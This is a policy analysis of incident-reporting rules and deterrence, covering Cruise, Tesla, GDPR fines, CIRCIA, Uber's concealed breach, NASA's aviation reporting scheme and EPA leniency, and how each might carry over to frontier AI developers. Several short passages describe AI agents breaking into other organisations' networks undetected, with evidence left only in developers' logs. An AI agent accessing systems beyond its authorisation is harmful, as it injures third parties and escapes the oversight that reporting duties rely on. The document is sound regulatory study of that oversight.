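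Poor internal communication made things worse. *Cruise's Handling of the October Incident* (Ziniti, 2024) reports that about 75 employees had joined an online channel to manage the crisis, but none watched the full video for hours after it became available. The company disbanded its response team soon after the crash. ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision* adds that Cruise kept giving the press an incomplete account instead of correcting it as the facts emerged.

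When Cruise and the press reported the causes the inquiry found, they did not mention fines. Perhaps nobody at Cruise made any calculation, or perhaps the possible fines were so small compared with the bad publicity that nobody needed to discuss them. Under the earlier formula, a company that stands to lose enough by reporting stays silent even if it is certain to pay the penalty.

Cruise gave NHTSA a video of the dragging, which is evidence that the omission from its report was not a deliberate calculation. NHTSA was very likely to discover the omission from the video, so leaving the dragging out could delay the bad publicity but hardly prevent it. A company calculating how to limit the damage to itself would have withheld the video or described the dragging.

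There are good reasons not to fully accept the inquiry's conclusion, however. Quinn Emanuel was working for a company under investigation by the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission, and employees had a strong incentive to describe their omissions as mistakes. Ten months later, Cruise admitted a charge that included intent to influence an investigation. A company may admit such a charge to end a case cheaply, but NHTSA also maintained that Cruise knew about the dragging when it filed both reports. Haste is a plausible excuse for the report filed the day after the crash, but a much weaker one for the report filed eight days later.

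If haste and confusion were the main causes, the threat of a larger fine could not have helped much during those first hours. It could have helped earlier, by giving Cruise a reason to appoint someone to check every report against the video. But Cruise already risked losing its permits, and that wasn't enough to make it prepare properly. Its managers may never have imagined that an incomplete description could put the permits at risk.

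### Late reports and redactions at Tesla

NHTSA has continued to enforce the order since the Cruise settlement, but slowly. On 19 August 2025, it opened an audit of Tesla's reporting (NHTSA, *Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements*, 2025). Tesla had filed many reports several months or more after the crashes, although they were due within one or five days of Tesla receiving notice. Tesla attributed the delays to a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed (Claims Journal, 2025). NHTSA issued its *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) in September.

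At the 2025 rate, one report that was 180 days late could cost Tesla about $5 million, and ten could cost $50 million. NHTSA does not appear to have announced any penalty. To tell whether Tesla concealed a crash or did not know about it, the agency has to establish when Tesla learned of it, as with Laube and Böhme's audits.

NHTSA was also patient in a separate investigation of Tesla cars that had run red lights or driven on the wrong side of the road. In January 2026 it gave Tesla five more weeks, until 23 February, to answer its questions (Ott, 2026, *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech*). *Government Tells Tesla That This Is Definitely the Last Time* (Landymore) notes that late answers could have cost Tesla up to $27,874 a day. Five weeks at that rate come to about $976,000, or 60 cents for each of the 1.64 million cars Tesla delivered in 2025.

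Tesla also uses the order's confidentiality rules heavily. Landymore reports that the company's redactions have removed the narrative and even the date of some crashes. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, November 2026) identifies the crashes from federal filings and questions how much the public can learn from redacted records. NHTSA can still read the full narratives, but journalists and researchers can't check them against police reports or witnesses' accounts, so they can't help the agency find an omission like Cruise's.

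### What carries over to frontier developers

California could stop Cruise's service quickly because Cruise needed a permit. Frontier developers don't need one, so an authority would have to rely on a corrective order. The European Commission can issue such an order, but California cannot under SB 53. Car regulators are increasing their control over permission to operate. When NHTSA exempted Zoox's robotaxis from several vehicle standards in July 2026, it kept the power to authorise their operation in stages, according to Hunton's *NHTSA Takes Major Steps in Establishing an Autonomous Vehicle Framework* (2026). Zoox also needs state permission.

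Crashes are also much harder to hide than break-ins by AI agents. When a car hits someone on a city street, there is an injured person, and usually police officers, paramedics and bystanders can describe what happened. When an AI agent breaks into a company's network, the only good record may be in the developer's own logs. Neither of the two victims that Anthropic first reached in July 2026 had noticed anything. An AI developer in Cruise's position might therefore be much less likely to be caught, and fines would have to be larger to have the same effect.

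NHTSA can also define a reportable crash by facts that are easy to check, such as an airbag going off or an ambulance taking someone to hospital. For AI, unauthorised access to another organisation's system is easier to check than California's test for deception, which requires estimating the risk of a catastrophe.

Cruise left out post-crash details even though NHTSA explicitly asked for them on its form. The "short and plain statement" that California requires from AI developers would be even easier to leave incomplete. Requiring the relevant logs along with the statement would help, although an authority would need far longer to check them than to watch Cruise's 45-second video.

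NHTSA's old monthly statement might also suit frontier developers better than it suited carmakers, because there are few frontier developers and outsiders rarely see their incidents. A developer that had to confirm each month that it had no reportable incidents would first have to ask its engineers. If it denied an incident it knew about, prosecutors might be able to bring a charge like the one Cruise admitted.

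## Data breaches and cyberattacks: reporting backed by fines or by subpoenas

Companies have had to report personal data breaches and cyberattacks for much longer than AI developers have had to report incidents. The European Union fines companies that report a data breach late or not at all. For attacks on critical infrastructure, such as power, hospitals and banking, the United States has instead chosen to use requests for information and subpoenas, and it promises not to use a company's own report against it.

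The company that reports under these laws is usually the victim of a crime, even if its poor security made the crime easier. Legislators may be less willing to protect a frontier developer whose agents break into someone else's network, because the developer is not a victim.

### Europe's 72-hour rule

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), known as the General Data Protection Regulation or GDPR, has applied since May 2018. A company must tell its national data-protection authority about a breach within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. It can send the details in phases, so it can't wait until its investigation is finished to report the breach. It must also keep a record of every breach, including those it considers harmless, so that the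 authority can check its decisions later.

Under the GDPR, a company that fails to notify can be fined up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The same cap applies to violations of the specific duty to keep data secure. The cap doubles to €20 million or 4% for violating the regulation's basic principles. One of these principles also concerns security, so an authority can apply the higher cap to the worst security failures. For the hypothetical developer with a turnover of $20 billion, the two caps would be $400 million and $800 million.

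If a company breaks several rules through the same or linked activities, the total fine can't exceed the maximum for the most serious violation. A company that already faces the full 4% would therefore risk no additional fine by hiding the breach. This rarely matters in practice, because authorities usually set fines far enough below the caps that they can still raise them for concealment.

Unlike the AI Act's article on fines for developers of general-purpose models, the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation explicitly requires authorities setting a fine to consider how they learned of the violation and whether the company reported it. But in guidelines issued in 2017, Europe's data-protection authorities said that a company deserves no credit for merely filing a notice that the law requires. Germany gives companies more protection by barring its authorities from using a breach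 notice in fine proceedings against the company that filed it, unless the company consents.

### What late and incomplete notices have cost

Ireland's data-protection regulator fined Twitter €450,000 in December 2020 for reporting a data breach late and keeping inadequate records of it. A fault in Twitter's Android app had made some users' private posts public. The regulator judged that Twitter should have been aware of the breach by 3 January 2019 at the latest, but staff failed to alert the company's data-protection officer, and Twitter notified the regulator on 8 January, about two days late. Twitter blamed its staffing over the Christmas holidays.

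The Irish regulator first proposed fining Twitter $150,000 to $300,000, then raised the fine to $500,000 (about €450,000) after other countries' authorities objected. The final fine was less than 1% of the legal maximum of about $60 million.

The Dutch authority fined Booking.com €475,000 in 2021 for reporting a data breach 22 days late. Criminals had tricked hotel staff in the United Arab Emirates into revealing their login details and obtained data on more than 4,000 customers, including credit-card details for nearly 300 of them. The fine comes to about €21,600 for each day of delay.

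Meta's case shows how small the notification part of a fine can be. In 2018, attackers exploited a flaw in Facebook to get into about 29 million accounts. The Irish regulator fined Meta €251 million in December 2024, but only €8 million was for leaving information out of its breach notice and €3 million for poor records. The other €240 million was for failing to build data protection into the design of its systems.

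| Company | Failure to notify properly | Notification and records fine | Fine for the underlying failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter, 2020 | About two days late; poor records | €450,000 | None |
| Booking.com, 2021 | 22 days late | €475,000 | None |
| Meta, December 2024 | Incomplete notice; poor records | €11 million | €240 million |

Meta had also received a €91 million fine in September 2024 for storing users' passwords in readable form and failing to notify the regulator on time. The regulator announced only the total, not how much of it was for the late notice.

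If a company expected fines like those in the Facebook case and had a one in five chance of being caught if it stayed silent, it would report only if doing so cut the €240 million fine by almost 80%, even if reporting cost nothing. Facebook's chance of keeping the attack secret was much lower than four in five, since it had to log about 90 million users out of their accounts, but it would have had more reason to hide a less visible attack.

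All three companies in the table reported their breaches themselves, however late or incompletely. An authority can tell from a notice's dates that it is late, but it has no such evidence when a company never reports. Fines for lateness therefore fall mostly on companies that eventually come forward, and they could persuade a company that has already missed the deadline to stay silent. Fines like Twitter's are probably too small to keep many companies silent, but they also do little to deter lateness.

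### The American alternative

Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in 2022. It will require companies in critical sectors to report a substantial cyberattack to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it happened, and to report a ransom payment within 24 hours.

The enforcement section in Title 6 of the U.S. Code sets no fine for failing to report. If CISA's director has reason, such as a news story, to believe that a company has hidden an attack, the director can ask the company about it. If the company doesn't answer adequately within 72 hours, the director can issue a subpoena. The Attorney General can then ask a court to enforce the subpoena, and a judge can punish further refusal as contempt.

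The U.S. Code protects a company's report. Governments may not use information obtained solely through the report to regulate or punish the company, except where an authority lets companies meet its reporting rules by filing with CISA. Journalists can't obtain the report through public-records laws, and litigants can't use it as evidence or demand to see its drafts. Representative Moran's bill on AI incidents offers similar protection.

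CIRCIA does not give the company immunity for the attack. Customers can still sue over poor security and demand logs, emails and other records that the company didn't create solely for the report. The protection removes one reason to stay silent, the fear that the report itself will be used as evidence against the company.

A company that missed its deadline also has a strong reason to answer CISA's first request for information, because its answer gets the same protection as a report. If it waits for a subpoena, CISA can pass its answers to regulators or prosecutors. This is a small version of Ayres and Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid, in which refusing to cooperate leads to a harsher next step.

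The weakness of this design is that a company can wait to report until CISA asks. Suppose a company hides an attack, and there is a one in five chance that CISA will become suspicious. The company will probably never have to report, and if CISA does ask, it can answer within 72 hours, owe no fine and receive the same protection as a company that reported promptly. CIRCIA therefore gives a company that cares only about money a good reason to answer questions but hardly any reason to report before it is asked, unless it wants CISA's help with the attack.

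CISA's other sanctions only partly fill this gap. Under its proposed rule, *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) Reporting Requirements* (2024), the government could use procedures that may exclude a company from federal contracts. That could matter a great deal to a defence supplier but very little to a supermarket chain. Anyone who knowingly makes a materially false statement in a report or in an answer to CISA also risks prosecution, so until CISA asks for information, a company takes less legal risk by not reporting than by reporting falsely.

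None of this has been tried yet. CISA had to finish the rule by October 2025 and missed the deadline. It then set a target of May 2026 and later moved it to September, according to Hunton's *CISA Plans to Finalize Cyber Incident Reporting Regulations in September 2026* (2026). MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026) reported that CISA sent the final rule to the White House for review on 1 October 2026 and that the review was still under way on 11 November. National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) gives early 2027 as the expected effective date, almost five years after Congress passed the law.

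### What the paperwork costs

CISA's proposed rule contains an unusually detailed estimate of what a reporting duty costs. CISA estimates that the rule would cover 316,244 organisations, which would file 210,525 reports between 2023 and 2033. The total cost would be $2.6 billion, of which industry would pay $1.4 billion and the federal government $1.2 billion.

The industry share comes to about $4,400 per organisation over 11 years, or $400 a year. This is about $6,650 per report. An additional report would cost less than that, because CISA expects companies to spend the most on learning what the rule requires, then on preserving data, and then on reporting.

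These sums are much smaller than the $10 million cost of reporting assumed in the earlier examples, which also included leaks, lawsuits and delays. If a report cost only $6,650 and revealed no punishable breach, and the chance of discovery were one in five, a fine of about $33,000 would make reporting worthwhile. The paperwork that a developer might object to is therefore a very small part of the cost of a notification duty. Investigating what an AI agent did could be much more expensive than describing a stolen password, but a careful developer would have to do most of that work anyway.

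The duty is more expensive for the authority. CISA would spend about $5,700 per report, mainly on the staff and technology needed to receive, analyse and share the information. A legislature could save money by creating a reporting duty without funding staff to read the reports, but the system would not be useful.

Jaikaran (2024), in *CIRCIA*, compares CISA's estimate of the rule's cost with an estimate that cybercrime would cost the United States more than $450 billion in 2024. The rule's annualised cost is $244.6 million, so it would pay for itself if it reduced losses of that size by about 0.05%. Estimates of cybercrime losses are rough, and the rule would not apply to many victims, but the required reduction is still small. Achieving it depends on whether CISA can turn reports into timely warnings.

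### Uber's concealment

In late 2016, two hackers obtained data on about 57 million Uber passengers and drivers, including the licence numbers of about 600,000 drivers. They emailed Uber demanding money. The company paid them $100,000 in bitcoin through its bug bounty programme, which normally rewards researchers for reporting security flaws. It also had them sign agreements falsely stating that they had not taken any data.

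Uber had a special reason to disclose the breach because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was already investigating its security after an earlier one. Uber's security chief, Joe Sullivan, had testified to the FTC about ten days before he received the hackers' email. The company did not tell the FTC, its drivers or the public about the new breach for about a year. New managers took over in 2017, found out what had happened and disclosed it that November.

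In September 2018, Uber agreed to pay $148 million to settle with all 50 states and the District of Columbia. That is about $2.60 for each person whose data the hackers took. The settlement covered both the late disclosure and weak security, so it is unclear how much of the money was for the late disclosure. The Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €600,000 for the delay alone, under the national law that preceded the GDPR.

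Federal prosecutors also charged Sullivan personally. In October 2022, a jury convicted him of obstructing the FTC's investigation and concealing the hackers' felony. Prosecutors asked for 15 months in prison, but in May 2023 the judge sentenced him to three years' probation, 200 hours of community service and a $50,000 fine.

Sullivan argued on appeal that the agreements with the hackers had authorised their access after the fact and so left no felony to conceal. A federal appeals court rejected this in March 2025 and upheld the conviction. If it had accepted the argument, a company could have made almost any break-in count as authorised research by paying the intruder.

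Personal liability, unlike a corporate fine, still applies to an executive who has left the company. Uber dismissed Sullivan in 2017, and prosecutors charged him in 2020. The company avoided prosecution after admitting the concealment and cooperating.

The case is still a limited precedent for notification duties, because Sullivan's crimes were obstruction and concealment of a felony, not missing a deadline in a breach-notification law. The obstruction charge depended on an FTC investigation that was already open. A security chief who hides a breach when no authority is investigating may face much less personal risk. A request for information can therefore make silence riskier for individuals even when the company pays no fine.

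Security staff usually know about an incident first, but they don't always decide whether to disclose it. Prosecuting them for their superiors' decisions could discourage openness. Requiring a senior executive to certify the company's reports, as New York's proposed RAISE Act 2.0 would, makes it clearer who is responsible.

According to prosecutors, the hackers went on to attack other technology companies after Uber kept quiet about the breach. A prompt report might have led to their arrest sooner, or at least warned other companies about their methods.

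### Did breach-notification laws reduce harm?

The first American state law requiring companies to tell people about breaches of their personal data took effect in California in 2003. Other states followed at different times, so economists could compare states that had such laws with states that did not yet have them.

*Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) found that disclosure laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by an average of 6.1%. The study used consumers' identity-theft complaints to the FTC from 2002 to 2009 and accounted for lasting differences between states and national changes from year to year.

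This benefit is modest and may not be very robust. An earlier version of the paper, with data only up to 2006, found no statistically significant effect. The complaints are also an imperfect measure, because a letter about a breach may prompt people to check their accounts and report thefts they would otherwise have missed. That would make the laws look less effective than they are.

The laws may have worked by helping consumers protect themselves or by pushing companies to improve their security to avoid the embarrassment of notifying customers, but the study can't distinguish between the two. Neither mechanism would work as well under California's AI law, because incident reports go to a state office in confidence. An AI authority that keeps reports confidential would have to reduce harm itself, by warning other developers or ordering changes.

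### How many incidents stay hidden?

In July 2022, the FBI secretly entered the network of Hive, a gang that locked organisations' files and demanded ransoms, and watched it for about six months. This gave the FBI a count of victims that did not depend on their coming forward. The FBI's director, Christopher Wray, said that only about 20% of Hive's victims had reported to law enforcement. The figure shows how incomplete voluntary reporting can be, even when the crime is serious and the victim needs help. It is not a compliance rate for the GDPR or CIRCIA, because it covers only one gang and many of the victims had no legal duty to contact the police.

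Listed companies have their own reason to hide attacks. *Do firms underreport information on cyber-attacks?* (Amir, Levi and Livne, 2018) compares attacks that companies disclosed with attacks that they withheld but outsiders later discovered. Share prices fell by about 0.7% after the disclosed attacks and by about 3.6% in the month when outsiders revealed the withheld ones. A company worth $20 billion would lose $140 million in the first case and $720 million in the second.

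Amir and colleagues took the larger fall as a sign that managers hide the more serious attacks. It might also reflect investors punishing concealment, which would give managers a good reason to disclose. They estimated that managers disclose when investors already think there is about a 40% chance of an attack. This estimate depends on a model of what investors believe, and the sample leaves out attacks that nobody ever discovered. But the estimate fits the 2026 AI incidents, most of which developers disclosed when outsiders already knew or were about to find out.

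### What a rising number of reports means

European authorities receive many more data breach notices than they did in 2018. According to the law firm DLA Piper's yearly survey, the daily average was 247 in the GDPR's first eight months, 363 in the year to January 2025 and 443 in the following year.

An authority can't tell from a rise in breach notices whether companies have become more honest. Suppose notices increase from 500 to 750 in a year. Companies may have reported 50% of 1,000 breaches in the first year and 75% of 1,000 in the second. They may have reported 50% in both years while the number of breaches rose to 1,500. Or the extra 250 notices may all concern trivial events that companies used to ignore, in which case they mostly waste the authority's time.

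Differences between countries suggest that reporting habits strongly affect the number of notices. According to DLA Piper, Dutch organisations filed 33,471 notices in the year to January 2025, and German ones filed 27,829. That is more than five times as many per person in the Netherlands, although both countries have the same deadline and the same caps on fines. Dutch organisations probably do not suffer five times as many breaches per person. They had two more years of practice because a national notification law had applied there since 2016, and they may also report less serious events. Germany's protection against the use of notices in fine proceedings has evidently not closed the gap.

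There is little good evidence on whether large fines changed reporting. In the United Kingdom, breach notices rose from 3,311 in the year to March 2018 to 13,840 the following year, when the GDPR took effect. Breaches surely didn't quadruple, so the new law must have changed what organisations reported. But the duty to notify and the much higher fines arrived together, so it is impossible to say how much of the increase each caused.

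Fines may also discourage reporting. The average number of breaches reported each day in Europe fell slightly, to about 300, in the year to January 2023. DLA Piper suggested that organisations might have become warier of reporting because it could lead to investigations, fines and compensation claims. That was a guess about one year's fall, and the average has since risen well above its earlier level while authorities continued to impose large fines.

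Over-reporting is easier to explain, because a company can be fined for failing to report a breach but not for reporting something unnecessarily. Suppose a notice costs €4,500 to file, the fine for omitting a required one is €450,000, and the chance that the omission is discovered is one in five. If filing has no other cost, the company should file whenever there is more than a 5% chance that the law requires it. For events close to that 5% threshold, about nineteen out of twenty notices would be unnecessary.

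Regulators have seen signs of over-reporting. A few months into the GDPR, the British data-protection authority said it was getting about 500 calls a week on its breach line, and that roughly a third of the callers decided after talking to its staff that they had nothing to report. In the United States, listed companies have had to disclose material cyberattacks since December 2023. By May 2024, an official at the Securities and Exchange Commission was asking them not to use the form's section for material attacks to report attacks they had not determined to be material. According to Mondaq's *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity On Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026), companies responding to CISA's proposal warned that its broad definition of an incident would flood the agency with low-impact reports.

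For frontier AI, too many reports would be better than too few, because officials can discard trivial reports but can't investigate incidents that nobody reports. There are also only a few developers, who would find it hard to overwhelm a competent authority. Even so, a duty to report every unexpected action would make the serious cases hard to find, since one developer might run hundreds of thousands of tests.

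### Europe's plan to require fewer reports

The European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in November 2025 as part of a package to simplify digital rules. The member states agreed on their version on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). According to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), their text would require a company to notify the authority of a breach only if it is likely to result in a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. Companies would have 96 hours to notify instead of 72.

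The extra day would have made little difference in the cases above. Twitter would still have been about a day late, and Booking.com three weeks late. The higher threshold matters more because many breaches that companies must report today pose some risk but not a high one. If the change passes, the number of notices will probably fall even if the number of breaches and the rate of compliance stay the same.

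The threshold would also give companies more discretion. Today, a company that wants to avoid reporting a breach has to argue that it is unlikely to cause any risk, which is difficult if criminals have obtained personal data. Under the new rule, the company could admit that there was a risk but argue that it wasn't high. Authorities would receive fewer trivial notices but would have to rely more on the judgment of companies that may not want to report.

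The package would make reporting simpler as well as less frequent. Companies often have to report one cyberattack under several European laws. According to Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* (2026), the Commission wanted a single EU-level entry point for these reports, but the member states prefer one in each country. Either option would reduce paperwork without hiding any incidents from the authorities. The changes are not yet law, and The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reported that negotiations would begin only after the European Parliament had agreed its own position.

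## Aviation and pollution control: leniency for reporters and the measured effect of fines

Since the 1970s, American aviation regulators have waived penalties for people who report their own mistakes, and environmental regulators have offered companies similar leniency since the 1990s. Pollution control provides much better evidence on fines than data-breach law does, because large factories must measure what they discharge and report it every month, whether or not they have broken a rule.

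### Why pilots confess to NASA

In December 1974, an airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had nearly made the same mistake in the same place, but the warning never got beyond that airline. AOPA's *NASA ASRS Reports*, a guide from an aircraft owners and pilots association, traces the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) to a 1974 crash investigation that revealed a lack of information sharing in aviation.

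The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) launched the Aviation Safety Reporting Program in 1975. Few pilots would want to confess to the FAA, because it can fine them and suspend their licences. So it asked NASA, the US space agency, which cannot punish pilots, to receive and analyse the reports. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) explains that this arrangement protects reporters' anonymity and so increases the flow of information.

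Anyone can file a report with NASA, including pilots, air traffic controllers, flight attendants and mechanics. NASA date-stamps the strip of the form that has the reporter's name on it and sends it back as a receipt, without keeping a copy. It then removes anything else that could identify the people involved. The FAA promises not to ask for the reports and, with narrow exceptions, not to use them in enforcement. In 2021 the FAA wrote that NASA had never breached the system's confidentiality.

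The receipt matters if the FAA learns about the mistake from someone else, such as a controller. The FAA can still investigate and find that the pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if:

- the violation was inadvertent;
- the pilot filed the report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it;
- the FAA hasn't found the pilot in violation during the previous five years; and
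- the case doesn't involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.

NASA passes reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board, without removing the names.

This is more generous than the leniency in the earlier calculations, where a company that reported its breach was certain to owe a reduced fine. A pilot who reports to NASA is no more likely to be caught, and faces no penalty if the FAA finds out some other way. Suppose there is a 2% chance that the FAA will notice a mistake, and a suspension would cost the pilot $20,000 in lost pay. A pilot who stays silent then loses $400 on average, while one who reports spends only the time needed to fill in a form.

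People have filed more than 1.5 million reports with the system, according to Boldmethod, a pilot-training site. That is about 30,000 a year even if spread over fifty years. When the FAA moved to narrow the program's immunity in 1979, critics warned that the change would damage safety, but people evidently kept reporting. The total doesn't measure what share of mistakes people report or how many crashes the reports have prevented.

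### The Environmental Protection Agency's discount

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) offers leniency to companies that report to the agency itself. Its Audit Policy dates from the mid-1990s, and EPA (2000) revised it to give companies 21 days to disclose a violation. A company must meet nine conditions to get the full discount:

| Condition | What the company must do | Likely purpose |
|---|---|---|
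| Systematic discovery | Find the violation through an audit or a compliance management system | Rewards companies that look for problems |
| Voluntary discovery | Find it without relying on monitoring that the law already requires | Gives no credit for compulsory data |
| Prompt disclosure | Tell the EPA within 21 days of discovery | Limits time for weighing the odds of being caught |
| Independent discovery | Disclose before the EPA would probably have found out | Gives no credit for last-minute confessions |
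| Correction | Fix the violation, normally within 60 days | Ends the harm |
| Prevention | Take steps to stop it happening again | Makes confession more than a formality |
| No repeat violations | Have no recent record of similar violations | Stops routine use of the discount |
| No excluded violations | Have caused no serious harm or imminent danger, and broken no earlier order | Keeps penalties for the worst cases |
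| Cooperation | Give the EPA the information it needs | Lets the agency check the account |

An environmental penalty normally has two parts, one for the gravity of the violation and one to recover what the company gained by breaking the rule. According to EPA (2021), a company that meets all nine conditions owes nothing for gravity. If it meets every condition except systematic discovery, the EPA reduces the gravity part by 75%. In both cases, the agency can still collect the company's gain. According to Goldberg Segalla's *Changes in EPA Audit Policy Q&A Promotes Voluntary Self-Disclosure*, a law firm's summary, the agency also won't recommend criminal prosecution or routinely ask for audit reports that might trigger an investigation.

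Leniency makes the breach itself cheaper, and recovering the gain partly solves this problem. In the earlier example, a developer with a 90% discount could commit a breach worth $100 million, report it and come out $30 million ahead. If the authority instead collects $100 million of the $600 million fine to recover the gain and waives the rest, reporting costs the developer $110 million, including $10 million for the report itself. That is less than the $120 million expected cost of silence, so the developer still reports. But it loses $10 million overall, so it would have done better to obey the rule.

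The method fails when a breach is very profitable. If the breach were worth $200 million and the total fine stayed at $600 million, reporting would cost $210 million, while silence would still cost only $120 million. The gain is also much harder to calculate for an AI developer than for a factory, which may have saved little more than the price of the equipment it didn't buy.

Nearly 28,000 facilities disclosed violations between 1995 and 2020, according to EPA figures reported by the trade publication EHS Daily Advisor. The agency refused leniency because of serious harm or imminent danger fewer than a dozen times, which is less than once per 2,000 facilities. One refusal involved a release that forced an evacuation, and another an employee's death. Either the companies that disclosed had seldom caused serious harm, or those that had caused it didn't disclose because they knew they wouldn't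 qualify.

### Which companies confess, and do they improve?

Companies seem to disclose mostly minor violations. In *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004), Pfaff and Sanchirico found that the violations companies disclosed under the Audit Policy were relatively minor, and many concerned reporting and record-keeping. Toffel and Short, in *Coming Clean...and Cleaning Up* (2007), cite evidence that firms do not report significant violations.

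In *Coerced Confessions* (2008), Short and Toffel compiled data on disclosures under the policy and found that facilities were more likely to report themselves if they had recently faced enforcement measures or if they had immunity from prosecution for what they disclosed. Leniency therefore seems to work alongside a threat of enforcement, as Kaplow and Shavell's theory predicts.

It is harder to tell whether reporting one's own violation is a sign of good management. Toffel and Short (2008), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, treat it as a signal, something a company does to show the regulator a quality the regulator can't observe. A signal is useful only if it is hard to fake. Signing a voluntary code is easy, so careless companies can do it too. Disclosing a violation is harder, because it draws attention to the company's faults and commits it to monitoring itself.

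The study looked at facilities covered by the Clean Air Act, the main federal law on air pollution. On average, facilities that committed to policing themselves had fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution, and regulators scrutinised them less. But both effects were clear only among facilities that already had clean records.

The published version is more favourable. Toffel and Short (2011) conclude that companies that disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves improved both their compliance and their environmental performance, so the lighter enforcement they received seemed justified. But these companies chose to disclose, and some may have been improving anyway. A company could also disclose a minor violation to keep inspectors away from a worse one.

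*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) used data on Clean Air Act facilities from 1993 to 2003. Facilities were more likely to keep their promises to police themselves if regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and if they had made those promises without an explicit threat of sanctions. Facilities with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to follow through. An authority that wants sincere commitments should inspect often but be careful about using threats to get them, and it shouldn't expect a confession to reform a company that often breaks the rules.

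### One fine and 217 mills

The best-known evidence for fines comes from American pulp and paper mills. Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance*, studied 217 large mills under 23 state and federal regulators, using records from 1988 to 1996. Each mill measured two common pollutants in its wastewater and reported them every month. In an average month, slightly more than 2% of mills violated their permits by exceeding a pollutant limit, and 99 of the 217 did so at least once.

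Shimshack and Ward estimated how the chance of a violation changed after the regulator fined a mill, controlling for mill size, earlier emissions, season and lasting differences between mills. Regulators may inspect mills they already suspect, which can make inspections appear to cause violations. To reduce this problem, Shimshack and Ward used inspection rates at other mills in the same jurisdiction to estimate the effect of inspections.

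One additional fine reduced violations across the regulator's jurisdiction by about 64% in the following year. In a state with 20 mills and the average violation rate, that would mean fewer than two violations a year instead of about five. The effect fell to about 27% in the second year. Other mills responded almost as strongly as the fined mill, probably because a fine shows every mill in the state what the regulator is willing to do.

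Formal notices and administrative orders had no detectable effect on compliance, and an additional inspection had a much smaller effect than an additional fine. The law required at least one inspection a year and mills received 1.1 on average, so the study compares frequent inspections with slightly more frequent ones and doesn't show what would happen if regulators stopped inspecting. An order to withdraw a developer's main product is a much stronger threat than an order to comply with a water permit, so corrective orders could still work on AI developers.

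The size of the fine mattered less than whether there was one. A 1% increase in fines reduced violations by about 0.11%, so doubling them would reduce violations by roughly 7%. *Certainty of Punishment*, a later study of environmental compliance, notes that earlier research on regulatory compliance had never formally compared the effects of more likely and more severe punishment. The results from the mills suggest that a regulator that has never fined anyone would gain more from imposing its first fine than from persuading the legislature to double the cap.

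These estimates call for some caution. A state that begins to fine mills may also become stricter in ways that the data don't record, and only eight of the 23 regulators imposed this kind of fine. The study also depends on the mills' own reports. Shimshack and Ward checked whether mills reported more pollution when an inspector was there, which would suggest that they under-reported at other times, and found no significant difference. But inspectors had to discuss their plans with the managers beforehand, so a mill that under-reported at other times could have escaped detection by polluting less during the visit.

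The mills kept reporting violations that could lead to fines, even though they had little hope of leniency. The Audit Policy gives no credit for violations found through compulsory monitoring. But a missing monthly report is easy to notice, and an employee who deliberately falsified one could go to prison. In the earlier formula, these risks amount to a very high penalty for silence, part of which falls on the employee. A regulator can therefore fine breaches heavily and still receive reports, if the reports are routine and falsifying them carries a severe penalty.

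### What the wider research finds

*Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014), a systematic review of research on corporate crime, is less encouraging about fines alone. A journal version, *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016), combined 80 estimates from 58 studies of new laws, punishments (such as fines), regulatory policies (such as inspections), and combinations of these.

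Measures used alone had mixed effects, mostly too weak to distinguish from zero, except for regulatory policy that involved consistent inspections and some education. Combinations of measures more reliably deterred both individuals and companies from offending. The reviewers took this as support for a mixed approach like Ayres and Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid.

This result doesn't necessarily contradict the study of the mills. Shimshack and Ward point out that earlier research on environmental enforcement looked only at the punished company, and so missed most of the effect they found. The review also averages across very different offences and punishments, and its underlying studies are of uneven quality, so it is weak evidence about any particular fine. It is still good evidence that punishment alone doesn't reliably work.

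Inspectors' behaviour also affects compliance. Makkai and Braithwaite (1994), in *Reintegrative Shaming and Compliance with Regulatory Standards*, compared inspections of Australian nursing homes about two years apart. Compliance improved where inspectors had made their disapproval clear while treating managers with respect. It got worse where inspectors had stigmatised managers or simply been tolerant. An AI authority that begins with dialogue therefore still has to say plainly when a developer has done something wrong.

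In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues arranged for a pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat to make extra inspections of randomly chosen plants, which only slightly improved compliance. They estimated that inspections reduced pollution three times as much when the regulator chose the plants, because it had a good idea of which ones were the worst. This is a reason to doubt that random audits, as in Laube and Böhme's model, are the best use of a small staff.

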